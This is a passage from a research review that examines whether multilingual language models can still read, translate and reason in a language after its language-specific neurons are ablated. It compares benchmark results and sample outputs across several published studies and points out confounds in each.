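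The residual stream also keeps what earlier layers added to it. In Qian and Scherrer's patching experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, the output language was finally settled at about layer 24 of 32. If Vicuna is similar, its stream already makes French words more likely by layer 30, and switching off a few neurons after that point leaves most of this effect in place.

A different explanation is that much of the damage in the first experiment was to reading. That experiment switched off neurons in all layers, including the early and middle ones, and losing either of those groups lowered reading scores in languages other than English. A model that can't follow an article can't summarise it. Zhao and colleagues did not test summaries with only the early or only the middle neurons off, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 26-point loss came from reading and how much from writing.

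Other work also suggests that control of the output language is spread over many neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) studied a model giving antonyms in several languages and found numerous language-specific neurons throughout the model, but no single neuron that controlled the output language. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that representations of the output language are most distinct in later layers, and predicts that interventions will work best there. These findings are compatible if "later" means roughly the last third of the network and no single small part of that third is indispensable.

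Switching off late neurons can ruin a model's writing if the neurons are chosen differently. Tezuka and Inoue also switched off late neurons, called Type-2 transfer neurons, but selected them for pushing the model towards the target language. Much of what LLaMA3-8B then wrote was gibberish. The models and methods differ too much for a close comparison, but the small effect that Zhao and colleagues found doesn't show that late neurons are unimportant for writing.

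### Gibberish and repetition

Tezuka and Inoue provide the best published descriptions of what altered models write. They gave three models open-ended prompts in Japanese, Dutch, Korean and Italian, such as a request to imagine a day when gravity reverses. They read 50 texts per language from the intact model, the model without its top 1,000 Type-1 neurons, and the model without its top 1,000 Type-2 neurons.

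| Model | Type-1 neurons off | Type-2 neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | Gibberish in every language | Gibberish in many texts, coherent answers in another language in some |
| Mistral-7B | Loops in Italian, fragments in Dutch, slightly more repetition in Japanese and Korean | Loops in Italian, short and broken-off texts in Dutch, occasional coherent answers in another language |
| Aya Expanse 8B | Mostly coherent, with some loss of fluency and variety | Much repetition, with some coherent answers in another language or a mixture of two |

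These are Tezuka and Inoue's impressions from reading the texts, not measurements. They relied on machine translation for Dutch, Korean and Italian, which they do not read well. Machine translation can make broken text look more fluent than it is. They do not say how many texts fell into each category, and they did not switch off random neurons as a control for this comparison.

Gibberish is the least informative kind of failure because it could mean that the model has lost the language, that it has understood the prompt but can't put an answer into words, or that the intervention has disturbed processing unrelated to language. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* describes this last risk for steering, which means changing activations to push a model towards some behaviour. Steering can move a representation to the right place along the directions that matter for language while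 degrading it along others, and switching neurons off could also cause this kind of damage.

Repetition is somewhat more informative, because the first sentence of a loop may be a sensible reply. Loops also depend on how the program picks tokens. Tezuka and Inoue always took the most probable token, which tends to encourage repetition. Tang and colleagues did too, but added a penalty for reusing tokens, which may have hidden the same tendency to loop in their altered model.

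### Mixed languages

Tang and colleagues asked, in Simplified Chinese, about a Mount Everest climber's emotions and the view. The mixed reply, from the altered model, opens with "I am a climber who has reached the summit of Mount Everest", in Chinese. The intact model opened with the same 17 characters, but the altered model wrote three of them in their Traditional forms. The other 14 are the same in both scripts. In this sentence, then, switching off the neurons changed only the script and left the Chinese grammar and vocabulary intact.

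Both models also turned "you are" in the question into "I am", so neither was simply copying. But the change takes little understanding, since a model could learn to answer "you are a climber" with "I am a climber" as a pattern.

The English sentence that follows, "I am a mountaineer who has climbed to the top of Mount Everest", is better evidence. The Chinese name for the mountain, 珠穆朗玛峰, represents the sound of its Tibetan name and ends with the character for "peak". It sounds nothing like "Everest", so the model must have connected the two names while its Chinese neurons were off. It might have been translating its own first sentence instead of the question, but it had to read Chinese either way.

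Next, the model returns to Chinese and writes the name of the mountain as 珠my朗ma峰. The Latin letters replace two characters pronounced *mu* and *ma*, so the model seems to have kept some information about how they sound. It could still produce both characters, because it had written them a few words earlier, one in its Traditional form. The failure is better described as the model becoming unreliable at choosing between scripts.

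The sentence ends with the climber feeling very excited and gratified. This answers the question about emotions, but it is weak evidence that the model understood the question, because almost any story about reaching a summit would mention excitement. A question with a less predictable answer would have been a better test. The published part of the reply stops before any description of the view. Tang and colleagues present the reply as a severe loss of ability in Simplified Chinese. That is a fair description of the writing, but the reply is also evidence that the model understood some of what it read.

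With its Korean Type-2 neurons switched off, Aya Expanse 8B gave a similar reply to a Korean question about the causes of overpopulation and its effects on city life. It mixed Korean with words in Chinese characters, which Tezuka and Inoue classify as Japanese. It defined overpopulation as a population beyond the ecological capacity of a region, then began to list causes. The question did not include this definition, so the model did more than repeat the wording of the prompt.

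### Coherent answers in another language

If an intervention blocks expression and leaves comprehension intact, the clearest sign should be a good answer in the wrong language. Tezuka and Inoue found such answers in all three models when Type-2 neurons were off, and report none for Type-1 neurons. This is the pattern to expect if Type-2 neurons mainly serve output and Type-1 neurons mainly serve input. They published these examples:

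| Model | Prompt | Reply with Type-2 neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | Japanese: write to your supervisor to apologise for missing a project deadline, and explain why | English: an email that apologises for missing the deadline and begins to give the reason |
| Mistral-7B | Italian: write to a seller who delivered wrong or damaged goods, and ask for a refund or replacement | English: an email from a customer who received a damaged product and wants a replacement or refund |
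| Aya Expanse 8B | Japanese: what causes climate change, and how might it affect the environment? | Chinese: human activity, especially burning fossil fuels and cutting down forests |

The Italian example is the most striking because the altered model did better than the intact one. Before the intervention, Mistral replied in fluent Italian but wrote as the seller's support team, thanking the customer for getting in touch. With the Type-2 neurons off, it wrote as the customer, as the prompt had asked, but in English. The model could therefore follow this prompt without being able to answer in Italian, though a single pair of texts doesn't show that the intervention improved comprehension.

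The Japanese prompt about climate change is weaker evidence. Many Japanese content words are written in Chinese characters, including those for "climate", "environment" and "influence". A model that could no longer read Japanese but could still read Chinese might recognise the topic from these characters and write a general answer about climate change. The evidence from Italian has a similar weakness because many Italian words resemble Spanish, French or English ones. In both cases the model still got the meaning of the prompt, which counts as comprehension here, but it may have relied on other languages to do so.

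The languages the models switched to were often related to the language of the prompt, or shared characters with it. Tezuka and Inoue connect this with the residual stream, where representations of related languages stay close together until late in the network when Type-2 neurons are off. A small shift in the representation could therefore change the output to a nearby language.

These examples are good evidence that an altered model can sometimes understand a prompt in one language and answer in another. They don't show how often this happens, because Tezuka and Inoue chose them to illustrate a change of language. If 45 of the 50 texts were gibberish, the model's comprehension could have been badly damaged in most cases.

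### Forcing the model into another language

Some researchers choose the new language themselves, by switching off the neurons for the input language and activating those for another. Tang and colleagues published one example, in which they asked LLaMA-2-70B in Spanish how to improve time management, with its Spanish neurons off and its Chinese neurons on. Apart from the English word "Time" at the start, the model replied in fluent Chinese, suggesting making a plan, setting goals, avoiding distractions and using technology. This is better evidence of comprehension than the Everest reply, because the advice fits the question but does not appear in it. Activating Chinese neurons could account for the language of the reply but not for its topic.

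Gurgurov and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale, with six short questions in 21 languages. They set the input language's neurons to zero or a small negative value. They also increased the activation of each neuron for the target language, the one they wanted the model to write in, by that neuron's average activation on text in that language. A classifier, fastText, then identified the language of each reply.

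Llama-3.1-8B replied in the intended language in up to 55.4% of cases when the input language's neurons were switched off, compared with at most 43.3% when they were left on. This suggests that those neurons help keep the model writing in the input language. The method worked best for languages such as Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German, and was much less reliable for languages that probably had less training text. Replacing activations instead of adding to them gave at most 43.0%.

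The success rate does not measure comprehension. A fluent Korean sentence about the weather would count as a success even if the question asked for the model's name. Gurgurov and colleagues note that the quality of the forced replies needs more rigorous evaluation.

The three quoted replies make sense. Asked in German how it was, the model said in Japanese that it was well today. Asked in French for its name, it gave a Korean name, Kim Min-su. Asked in Russian where it came from, it replied in German that it came from Germany. The last two answers suit the language of the reply, so the activated neurons may have influenced what the model said as well as the language it used. All three questions are among the first phrases taught in most language courses, so a model could recognise them as familiar strings and still fail to understand a new sentence in the same language.

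Kojima and colleagues had already shown that a model can write in the right language but get the content wrong. They asked models to translate English sentences into "a target language" without naming it, and fixed the neurons for one language at their typical values. In Llama-2-7B, fixing the German neurons raised the share of German output from 0 to 66% and the BLEU score from 2.6 to 17.7. In the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM, the share of German rose from 0 to 56%, but the BLEU score stayed at 1.3. BLOOM often wrote German that was unrelated to the sentence, or repeated the English. A small XGLM model tended to write just the word "Deutsch".

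These models were reading English with the English neurons on, so the experiment doesn't test comprehension of a removed language. It does show why a success rate based only on the output's language can be misleading. By that measure, BLOOM did nearly as well as Llama-2-7B.

The wording of the prompt also affected the output. When Kojima and colleagues named German or Japanese as the language to translate into, activating another language's neurons usually had almost no effect. The exception was Chinese, whose neurons made Llama-2-7B answer 96% of requests for Japanese in Chinese. An explicit instruction may therefore also partly offset the loss of a language's neurons. A model that drifts into English when asked a question in Chinese might still write some Chinese if told to.

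A more recent test in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* replaces the activations of the source language's neurons with a language-neutral average and sets the target language's neurons to their usual values for that language. According to the paper, this "effectively spoofs the model's internal state". This test, too, is scored on the language of the output, so it is limited as evidence of comprehension in the same way.

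### Fallback languages

Gurgurov and colleagues also looked at which language a model writes in when they suppress its preferred language without activating another. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 70 questions in English and suppressed the neurons for one widely used language after another.

With the English neurons suppressed, the model answered in Spanish, French or Russian in a few cases. With French suppressed as well, it answered mainly in Russian, with some Italian, Spanish and Arabic. After Spanish, Italian and Portuguese were suppressed, the replies shifted towards Russian, Arabic and Chinese. After German, Russian and Arabic were suppressed, they shifted towards Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. Some answers in English, Spanish and French persisted throughout. Mistral-Nemo behaved similarly but favoured the languages in a slightly different order.

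A natural explanation is that several languages are candidates for the reply, and when the strongest is suppressed, the model uses the next strongest. This would fit blocked expression well, because the model could work out an answer first and lose only its usual way of expressing it. But Gurgurov and colleagues report which languages the replies were in, not whether the replies answered the questions, so their results don't distinguish a relevant answer in Russian from an unrelated Russian sentence.

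The intervention also differed from ordinary deactivation. Setting the neurons to zero did not produce the effect, so the researchers set them to −1 in Llama-3.1-8B and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo. Their description suggests that they applied these values to the gate, which in Llama models never normally falls below about −0.28. Fixing the gate at −1 reverses the sign of the term it multiplies and passes that term on at full strength instead of silencing the neuron, so the neuron may add a large and unusual signal to the residual stream.

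The fallback results therefore show the effect of pushing a model away from English, which may differ from the effect of removing its English neurons. LAPE finds very few English-specific neurons in this model, and setting their activations to zero evidently leaves it enough English to keep writing.

Researchers could learn much more about comprehension by also scoring these replies for relevance. A judge could translate each reply into English and try to pick out the question it answers from the full list. Guessing would succeed one time in six with Gurgurov and colleagues' six short questions, but only one time in 70 with the 70 longer ones. Even a modest rate of correct matches on the longer questions would therefore show that the model had understood some of what it read.

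## Can the model still read, translate from and reason about the language?

A model that has lost its neurons for a language can often still answer short questions in that language, sometimes almost as well as before. It is less clear whether a model can still read a language it can no longer write, because few researchers have tested both abilities under the same intervention. Two studies come close, but the results of each could have other explanations. Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, translation from the target language into English.

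### Reading passages with early or late neurons off

Zhao and colleagues tested Vicuna and Mistral on XQuAD passages and questions in German, Chinese or Spanish, with that language's neurons switched off in only the early layers or only the last few. As a control, they switched off equal numbers of random neurons.

In every language, accuracy fell further without the early neurons than without the late ones, but the size of the loss varied.

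| Model and language | All neurons on | Random early neurons off | Early language neurons off | Late language neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, German | 50.3 | 49.7 | 40.7 | 50.1 |
| Vicuna, Chinese | 55.7 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 54.1 |
| Vicuna, Spanish | 55.7 | 56.1 | 52.4 | 54.1 |
| Mistral, German | 48.5 | 48.2 | 42.4 | 47.9 |
| Mistral, Chinese | 64.3 | 63.9 | 54.9 | 62.7 |
| Mistral, Spanish | 54.1 | 54.3 | 47.5 | 53.2 |

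Switching off random neurons made almost no difference, so the number of neurons switched off does not by itself explain the early losses. However, the English score with random neurons off is identical in all three language comparisons, which suggests that Zhao and colleagues drew only one random set per setting.

Chinese was used to choose the layers, and leaving it out reduces the average early loss from 7.9 points to about 6.4 in Vicuna and from 7.4 to about 6.4 in Mistral. None of the late losses is above 1.6 points, which is small enough to be chance given that XQuAD has 1,190 questions per language.

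Some of the changes printed in the paper do not match its scores. With late neurons off, Vicuna scored 57.9 in English against a baseline of 57.5, but the paper prints the change as −0.4 instead of +0.4. With early neurons off, it scored 56.5, a loss of 1.0, but the paper prints a loss of 0.5. These errors are too small to affect the contrast between early and late layers.

Both models still kept about 85% of their reading scores outside English when their early neurons were switched off. Switching off neurons in every layer ruined the models' summaries, but Zhao and colleagues report no XQuAD scores for that intervention. Their XQuAD results therefore show that early neurons help with reading, but not how well a model reads when it can no longer write.

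### Choosing a label and copying out an answer

*Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compares two tasks that require very different amounts of writing. In XNLI, a model reads two sentences and chooses one of three labels to indicate whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it has to write the answer to a question about a passage, in the language of the passage.

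Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo were first trained on English examples of each task, then tested in other languages. Neurons were selected with LAPE, and their activations were set to zero. Vietnamese and Hindi are the only languages with results on both tasks.

| Model and language | XNLI accuracy | XQuAD exact match | XQuAD word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Vietnamese | 80.5 → 79.8 | 41 → 32 | 73.5 → 69.2 |
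| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 75.0 → 74.4 | 38 → 23 | 64.1 → 49.9 |
| Mistral Nemo, Vietnamese | 80.5 → 79.2 | 39 → 13 | 74.6 → 45.0 |
| Mistral Nemo, Hindi | 76.1 → 74.9 | 38 → 22 | 66.9 → 51.7 |

Guessing among XNLI's three labels would score about 33%, so the models kept at least 97% of their margin above guessing. Urdu was tested only on XNLI, where Llama lost 1.5 points and Mistral Nemo lost none. The same kind of intervention clearly raised perplexity in the target languages and cut exact matches on XQuAD by a fifth to two thirds in these two languages.

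Mondal and colleagues suggest that setting a neuron's activation to zero may not really deactivate it, since task performance hardly suffered. Their own XQuAD results for the LAPE neurons are hard to reconcile with this. Both sets of scores would be explained if the model could still understand the target language but not produce it, because copying out an answer requires writing in that language and choosing a label does not.

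The Chinese XQuAD scores also suggest a problem with output. In Llama 3.1, setting the neurons to zero reduced exact matches from 56% to 33% and F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, from 77.5 to 63.2. Setting them to their average values on Chinese text instead reduced exact matches to 10%, but F1 was still 62.8. In many cases the model evidently still found roughly the right part of the passage but did not reproduce the answer exactly.

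After a more drastic intervention, Mistral Nemo kept most of its comprehension in Hindi, as measured by XNLI, but lost most of it in Vietnamese. The researchers chose neurons by how often their activations were unusually high, and held them at the 10th percentile of their normal range. In Hindi, exact matches on XQuAD fell to zero and F1 to 11.9, but XNLI accuracy was still 66.3%, or about 77% of the original margin above guessing. In Vietnamese, XNLI accuracy fell to 40.7%, not far above guessing, and XQuAD scores also collapsed.

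XNLI is also an easier reading test than XQuAD because it uses two sentences instead of a passage, and a model may be able to guess some labels from the second sentence alone. A moderate loss of comprehension could therefore lower XQuAD scores but barely affect XNLI scores. Mondal and colleagues did not switch off random neurons for comparison, and they trained the models separately for the two tasks, so the altered models differed slightly. Their study is still among the better evidence that comprehension can survive, because the label task requires almost no output in the target language.

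### CRANE: multiple-choice questions and open-ended answers

Le and Li tested one model on multiple-choice and open-ended questions, with the same neurons turned off for both. This is the closest published experiment to a direct test of whether a model can still read a language it can no longer write.

Their method, CRANE, selects neurons by how much they contribute to the model's output. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with an output score and divides it among the units that produced it, working backwards one layer at a time. The total relevance R stays the same from layer to layer:

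Σ R⁽ˡ⁾ = Σ R⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾.

Combining a neuron's shares over all the tokens of a text gives one relevance value for that text. Le and Li repeat this for many texts in each language and compute the kurtosis of the values,

kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴,

where μ is their mean and σ their standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the rest. For example, a neuron with a relevance of 1 on one text in a hundred and 0 on all the others has a kurtosis of about 98. If its relevance were 1 on half of the texts and 0 on the other half, the kurtosis would be 1. CRANE looks for neurons whose kurtosis, compared with others in the same layer, is high for the target language and low for other languages.

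Adding a constant to every value leaves kurtosis unchanged, so CRANE can miss a neuron that contributes strongly and steadily to every Chinese text. It tends to select neurons that matter a lot for a few texts. The set it selects may therefore leave out much of what the model uses for ordinary Chinese.

Le and Li set the selected neurons to zero in LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model. They tested comprehension with MMLU in English, C-Eval in Chinese and Belebele in Vietnamese. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. MMLU and C-Eval use exam questions, which test knowledge as well as reading. To test production, Le and Li asked the model open-ended questions in each language and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 10.

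The table compares each language's own neurons with a random set of the same size. The percentages show how much of its margin above 25% the model kept on the first test, and how much of its margin above 1, the lowest possible score, it kept on the second.

| Language tested and neurons off | Multiple choice, % correct | Margin kept | Open-ended score | Margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Chinese neurons | 34.7 → 33.1 | 84% | 2.37 → 1.47 | 34% |
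| Chinese, random neurons | 34.7 → 31.7 | 69% | 2.37 → 2.16 | 84% |
| English, English neurons | 45.8 → 34.8 | 47% | 3.23 → 1.64 | 29% |
| English, random neurons | 45.8 → 42.5 | 84% | 3.23 → 2.10 | 49% |
| Vietnamese, Vietnamese neurons | 37.2 → 22.3 | None | 1.93 → 1.71 | 77% |
| Vietnamese, random neurons | 37.2 → 36.0 | 90% | 1.93 → 1.86 | 92% |

The Chinese result looks like blocked expression. The model kept most of its small margin on C-Eval but lost two thirds of its margin on open-ended questions. The matching random set did more harm to C-Eval performance and much less to the open-ended answers.

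But Le and Li also tested Chinese with the random set they had drawn to match the number of Vietnamese neurons. Turning off that set lowered C-Eval to 32.7% and the open-ended score to 1.43, so the model kept 79% of its C-Eval margin and 31% of its open-ended margin. This is almost the same pattern as with the Chinese neurons off, even though the random set was chosen without regard to language. Open-ended writing may be easier to disrupt than multiple-choice answers. Since the random sets had such different effects, only a comparison with many of them would show whether the Chinese neurons did anything unusual.

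The C-Eval margin is also too small for precise conclusions. The scores are consistent with a test on the benchmark's 1,346 validation questions, and a 1.6-point drop on that many questions could easily be chance. The model may have kept anywhere from about half of its margin to all of it.

Removing the English neurons impaired both comprehension and production in English, production somewhat more. It also reduced the C-Eval score to 28.0% and the Chinese open-ended score to 1.24, both lower than after removing the Chinese neurons. It is therefore a poor example of removing a single language, which fits earlier evidence that models use many of the same components for English and other languages.

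The Vietnamese result is the reverse of the Chinese one. Comprehension fell to the level of guessing, while the open-ended score hardly changed. A low starting score is a likelier explanation for this than damage on the input side. The intact model scored only 1.93 out of 10 on the open-ended questions, so its score could not fall much, whereas a model that cannot read Vietnamese should also fail to answer open-ended Vietnamese questions.

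Le and Li then switched off the same neurons in LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a version of the model trained for conversation, whose open-ended scores start much higher and so can drop further.

| Language and its own neurons off, chat model | Multiple choice, % correct | Margin kept | Open-ended score | Margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 34.9 → 34.6 | 97% | 6.83 → 6.20 | 89% |
| English | 47.2 → 44.2 | 86% | 7.99 → 5.94 | 71% |
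| Vietnamese | 40.7 → 28.7 | 23% | 7.01 → 4.94 | 66% |

The gap in Chinese nearly disappears, because neither ability suffered much. The Vietnamese pattern remains, so a low starting score cannot fully explain it. The language of the answers may help explain it. Zhao and colleagues avoided Llama2-chat in their own experiments because it consistently answered in English, whatever the language of the question. If it did so here too, the Vietnamese open-ended score measures whether the model understood a Vietnamese question well enough to answer it in English, not how well it writes Vietnamese.

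Switching off the English neurons lowered the Vietnamese open-ended score to 3.24, further than switching off the Vietnamese neurons did, which also fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, the model without its Vietnamese neurons still understood many short questions but could not follow the details of a Belebele passage. This remains a guess because Le and Li do not report which language the answers were in. They also give no random control for the chat model.

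They also combine the effects on different languages into a single score, LangSpec-F1. If Δ is the loss in the target language, Δ′ the largest loss in any other language and S the original score in the target language, the two parts are

P = Δ / (Δ + Δ′) and R = Δ / S,

and the score is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R). For Vietnamese comprehension in the base model, P is 0.58 and R is 0.40, giving 0.47. Le and Li write that CRANE consistently beats random selection on this measure. For Chinese comprehension, however, CRANE scored 0.08 and the random set 0.15. LangSpec-F1 also treats losses in reading and writing alike, so a high value does not show which of them a set of neurons supports.

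Removing LAPE neurons had almost no effect in this experiment. Without the Chinese LAPE neurons, the base model scored 34.1% on C-Eval and 2.67 on the open-ended questions, slightly higher than the original 2.37. Comprehension and production both survived, so the result does not show whether one can be lost without the other.

### Mathematics

Mathematics problems give a cleaner measure than most of these tests, because the answer is a number that looks the same in every language and is hard to guess. Zhao and colleagues used MGSM, a set of school-level word problems, in English and five other languages. They did not test early and late layers separately, so their MGSM results cannot show which matters more.

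| Neurons off | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, other languages | Mistral, English | Mistral, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 13.1 | 46.0 | 26.3 |
| Random, middle layers | 18.4 | 12.2 | 39.2 | 24.0 |
| Language-specific, middle layers | 7.2 | 3.4 | 38.2 | 18.4 |
| Language-specific, early and late layers | 18.1 | 8.3 | 44.0 | 18.1 |
| Language-specific, all except middle-layer attention | 19.0 | 7.8 | 46.2 | 18.3 |

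The last row is the most useful for judging comprehension, because a model has to read the problem and work out how its quantities are related to get the right number. With language-specific neurons turned off everywhere except in the attention blocks of the middle layers, Mistral still solved 70% as many non-English problems as before, and Vicuna solved 60% as many.

When Zhao and colleagues also switched off the attention neurons in the middle layers, average summary scores fell to almost zero. They did not test reading and writing under the same intervention, so the results do not show whether the models could still read a language they could no longer write. Vicuna's maths scores suggest that the remaining neurons could matter a lot. With all the middle-layer neurons switched off, including those in attention, it solved only 3.4% of the problems outside English, although its English score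 also collapsed.

The drop in accuracy differs widely between languages, which the averages don't show. In the last row's experiment, Mistral's accuracy fell from 31.2% to 27.6% in Spanish, but from 21.2% to 9.6% in German. A model can also get maths problems wrong because it writes poorly. The prompt asks it to think step by step, and if it writes the steps in broken German, it may make mistakes in the calculation even though it understood the question. MGSM scores therefore probably understate how much comprehension survives.

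In Mistral, disabling random middle-layer neurons as a control lowered the English score by 6.8 points, nearly as much as the 7.8 points lost by disabling language-specific ones. Most of the English loss may therefore come from general damage to the middle layers. In other languages, disabling random neurons lowered scores by 2.3 points and disabling language-specific ones lowered them by 7.9, so the choice of neurons made a difference there.

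### General knowledge

X-CSQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, so guessing would score 20%. Zhao and colleagues altered only the middle layers for this test. Switching off language-specific feed-forward neurons lowered accuracy outside English from 39.5% to 37.5% in Vicuna and from 37.5% to 35.1% in Mistral, while accuracy in English hardly changed. Switching off language-specific attention neurons lowered accuracy outside English to 30.3% in Vicuna and 28.9% in Mistral, and also hurt accuracy in English.

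Zhao and colleagues infer that feed-forward neurons supply knowledge specific to a language, while attention supports reasoning that all languages share. One result from Vicuna fits this poorly. Without the attention neurons for German, the model's accuracy fell from 57.8% to 34.8% in English, but only from 43.8% to 43.4% in German. If German questions required the same reasoning, German accuracy should have fallen much further. Mistral's Russian result neither supports nor contradicts the inference, because the intact model scored only 14.1%, which is below chance.

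Tezuka and Inoue tested knowledge on MKQA after switching off Type-1 transfer neurons, using only questions on which the intact model had an F1 score above 0.5. In LLaMA3-8B, average F1 fell by 0.49 in Italian and 0.41 in Dutch, from 0.64 in both languages. It fell by 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered F1 by at most 0.04.

Dutch and Italian also lost the most in Mistral-7B and Aya Expanse 8B. This is surprising, because Japanese and Korean start further from the shared space and should depend more on the neurons that move them there. Scoring may be part of the reason. MKQA answers are short, and many of the questions that a model can answer well in Japanese or Korean might have a number or a familiar name as the answer, which could be easier to produce after damage.

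Tezuka and Inoue also used MMLU-ProX, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning whose questions have up to ten options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after they switched off the Type-1 neurons.

| Model | Japanese | Korean | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 20.3 → 0 | 21.2 → 0 | 27.1 → 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 17.5 → 7.2 | 15.9 → 4.5 | 24.6 → 14.8 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 26.5 → 16.9 | 27.0 → 18.5 | 32.1 → 23.7 |

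LLaMA3-8B scored exactly zero in all 14 subjects and all three languages. A model that understood nothing but still picked an option would get about 10% right, so LLaMA3-8B must have stopped giving valid answers. Mistral's scores in Japanese and Korean are also below chance. Aya's scores are easier to interpret, and suggest that it kept about 40% to 60% of its margin above chance after losing the Type-1 neurons. Losing random neurons had almost no effect on any of the models.

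These results fit the idea that Type-1 neurons support comprehension. But Tezuka and Inoue do not report English scores for the same interventions, so the neurons might matter for answering questions in any language. LLaMA3-8B wrote gibberish with these neurons turned off, which also supports this second explanation.

The benchmark runs covered only Type-1 neurons, so the most informative comparison is missing. If Type-2 neurons mainly serve output, a model without them should still score well on MMLU-ProX when the experimenter reads its choice from the probabilities of the option letters. The only evidence that such a model understands anything comes from a few sample texts.

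### Damage to language in general

Some experiments damage a model's handling of language as a whole. They test whether the model can still reason about a text after losing part of its grammar, but not what happens when one language is removed.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looked for the neurons that six models use in 46 tasks. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and reasoning about other people. Each task used pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct continuations, such as "the key" and "the keys", which require different verbs. For each task, the researchers estimated how much every neuron contributed to the right choice. They then replaced the activations of the top 0.1% of neurons with their values from the other prompt in the pair.

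Disrupting the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 points on average, but on reasoning tasks by less than 0.5. The models still had to read the reasoning problems, so they apparently didn't need the disrupted neurons for that. However, the language tasks mostly test form, so the selection may have missed the neurons that connect words with their meanings.

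Han and colleagues also give one example of free writing. They asked Qwen2.5-32B, in English, how a rubber band left in a hot car for several days would differ from one kept at room temperature. With its general language neurons off, the model made errors in grammar and word form but correctly explained that the heated band would pull back more weakly and not return fully to its original length. With its physical-reasoning neurons off, it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong.

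This is a single answer and may not be typical. To make the effects visible, the researchers switched off the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%. In a related test on the same model, disrupting 5% of the neurons for one kind of task lowered accuracy on other kinds by 16.6 points on average. That test used misleading activations instead of zeros, which generally does more harm. Still, the result suggests that an intervention this large often damages reasoning as well.

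Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, offer less direct evidence about a single language. They used brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. A statistical model predicted each person's brain responses from a language model's vectors for the same text. Zeroing a small set of parameters important for one language weakened the predictions mainly for native speakers of that language.

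The language models read the story without generating any text, so the damage seems to have changed how they represented it. But the vectors came from the last layer, which a model also uses to predict the next word, so the result could reflect damage to production. It also does not show whether a model could still have answered questions about the story.

### Translation

No study of language-specific neurons appears to report scores for translation into English with the source language's neurons turned off. The available experiments either test translation from English or do not separate the two directions.

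An early example is *Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2021), which describes a translation model in which some neurons serve all languages and others serve particular language pairs. Erasing half of the neurons for one pair greatly reduced that pair's BLEU score and lowered the scores of other pairs only slightly. Erasing 20% of the general neurons lowered every pair's score by about 15 to 20 points. Because the specific neurons belonged to pairs of languages, the loss from erasing them could have come from reading the source or writing the translation.

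More recent work, including Kojima and colleagues' experiments on translation from English, mostly strengthens neurons instead of removing them. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) reports that amplifying LAPE neurons improved translation from English into most of 17 languages when the prompt did not name the target language, and that the gains were smaller when it did. Gurgurov and colleagues found that activating a language's neurons typically improved scores on several benchmarks, including Belebele. These improvements do not show what a model can still do without those neurons.

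Ablating features gives more relevant evidence, but this experiment also tested translation into the removed language rather than from it. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2 2B translate single English words into Spanish, French and German. They grouped sparse features that were active together, then set whole groups to zero. When they removed the group for Spanish, the most likely translation of "love" changed from "Amor" to "Love". When they removed the group for the word itself, the most likely outputs were unrelated Spanish words such as "El" and "La".

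The model could therefore lose either the word or Spanish as its output language while keeping the other, as one would expect if it represents content and output language separately. But repeating "Love" requires no knowledge of Spanish and little understanding of English, since the word is in the prompt. The informative test would be to ask the model to translate "amor" into English with the same Spanish features off.

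Unlearning research has not filled the gap either, since Shilov and colleagues measured only their model's loss on Spanish text.

The closest thing so far to a translation from a removed language is the English sentence in the Mount Everest reply that Tang and colleagues published. Testing a few hundred less predictable sentences would show whether that reply was typical.

### The main results side by side

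| Study | Intervention | Comprehension result | Production result | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Early language neurons off | XQuAD outside English down 7.9 points (Vicuna) and 7.4 (Mistral) | Not tested | Layer groups chosen using Chinese XQuAD |
| Zhao and colleagues | Late language neurons off | XQuAD outside English down 1.1 and 1.0 points | Summaries down 1.1 and 1.5 points | Too little damage to writing |
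| Zhao and colleagues | All language neurons off except middle-layer attention | MGSM outside English from 13.1 to 7.8 and from 26.3 to 18.3 | Not tested, but summaries collapsed with all language neurons off | No production score for the same intervention |
| Mondal and colleagues | LAPE neurons set to zero | XNLI down by at most 1.5 points | Higher perplexity, and XQuAD exact matches down 9 to 33 points | XQuAD also requires harder reading |
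| Le and Li | Chinese neurons off, base model | C-Eval from 34.7 to 33.1 | Open-ended score from 2.37 to 1.47 | A random set had nearly the same effects |
| Le and Li | English neurons off, base model | MMLU from 45.8 to 34.8 | Open-ended score from 3.23 to 1.64 | Heavy damage to other languages |
| Le and Li | Vietnamese neurons off, base model | Belebele from 37.2 to 22.3 | Open-ended score from 1.93 to 1.71 | Production score close to the minimum beforehand |
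| Tezuka and Inoue | Type-1 neurons off | MMLU-ProX down 8 to 27 points | From gibberish to mostly coherent text, depending on the model | Invalid answers, and no English comparison |
| Tezuka and Inoue | Type-2 neurons off | No benchmark scores | Gibberish or repetition, with some sensible answers in another language | Only selected examples show comprehension |
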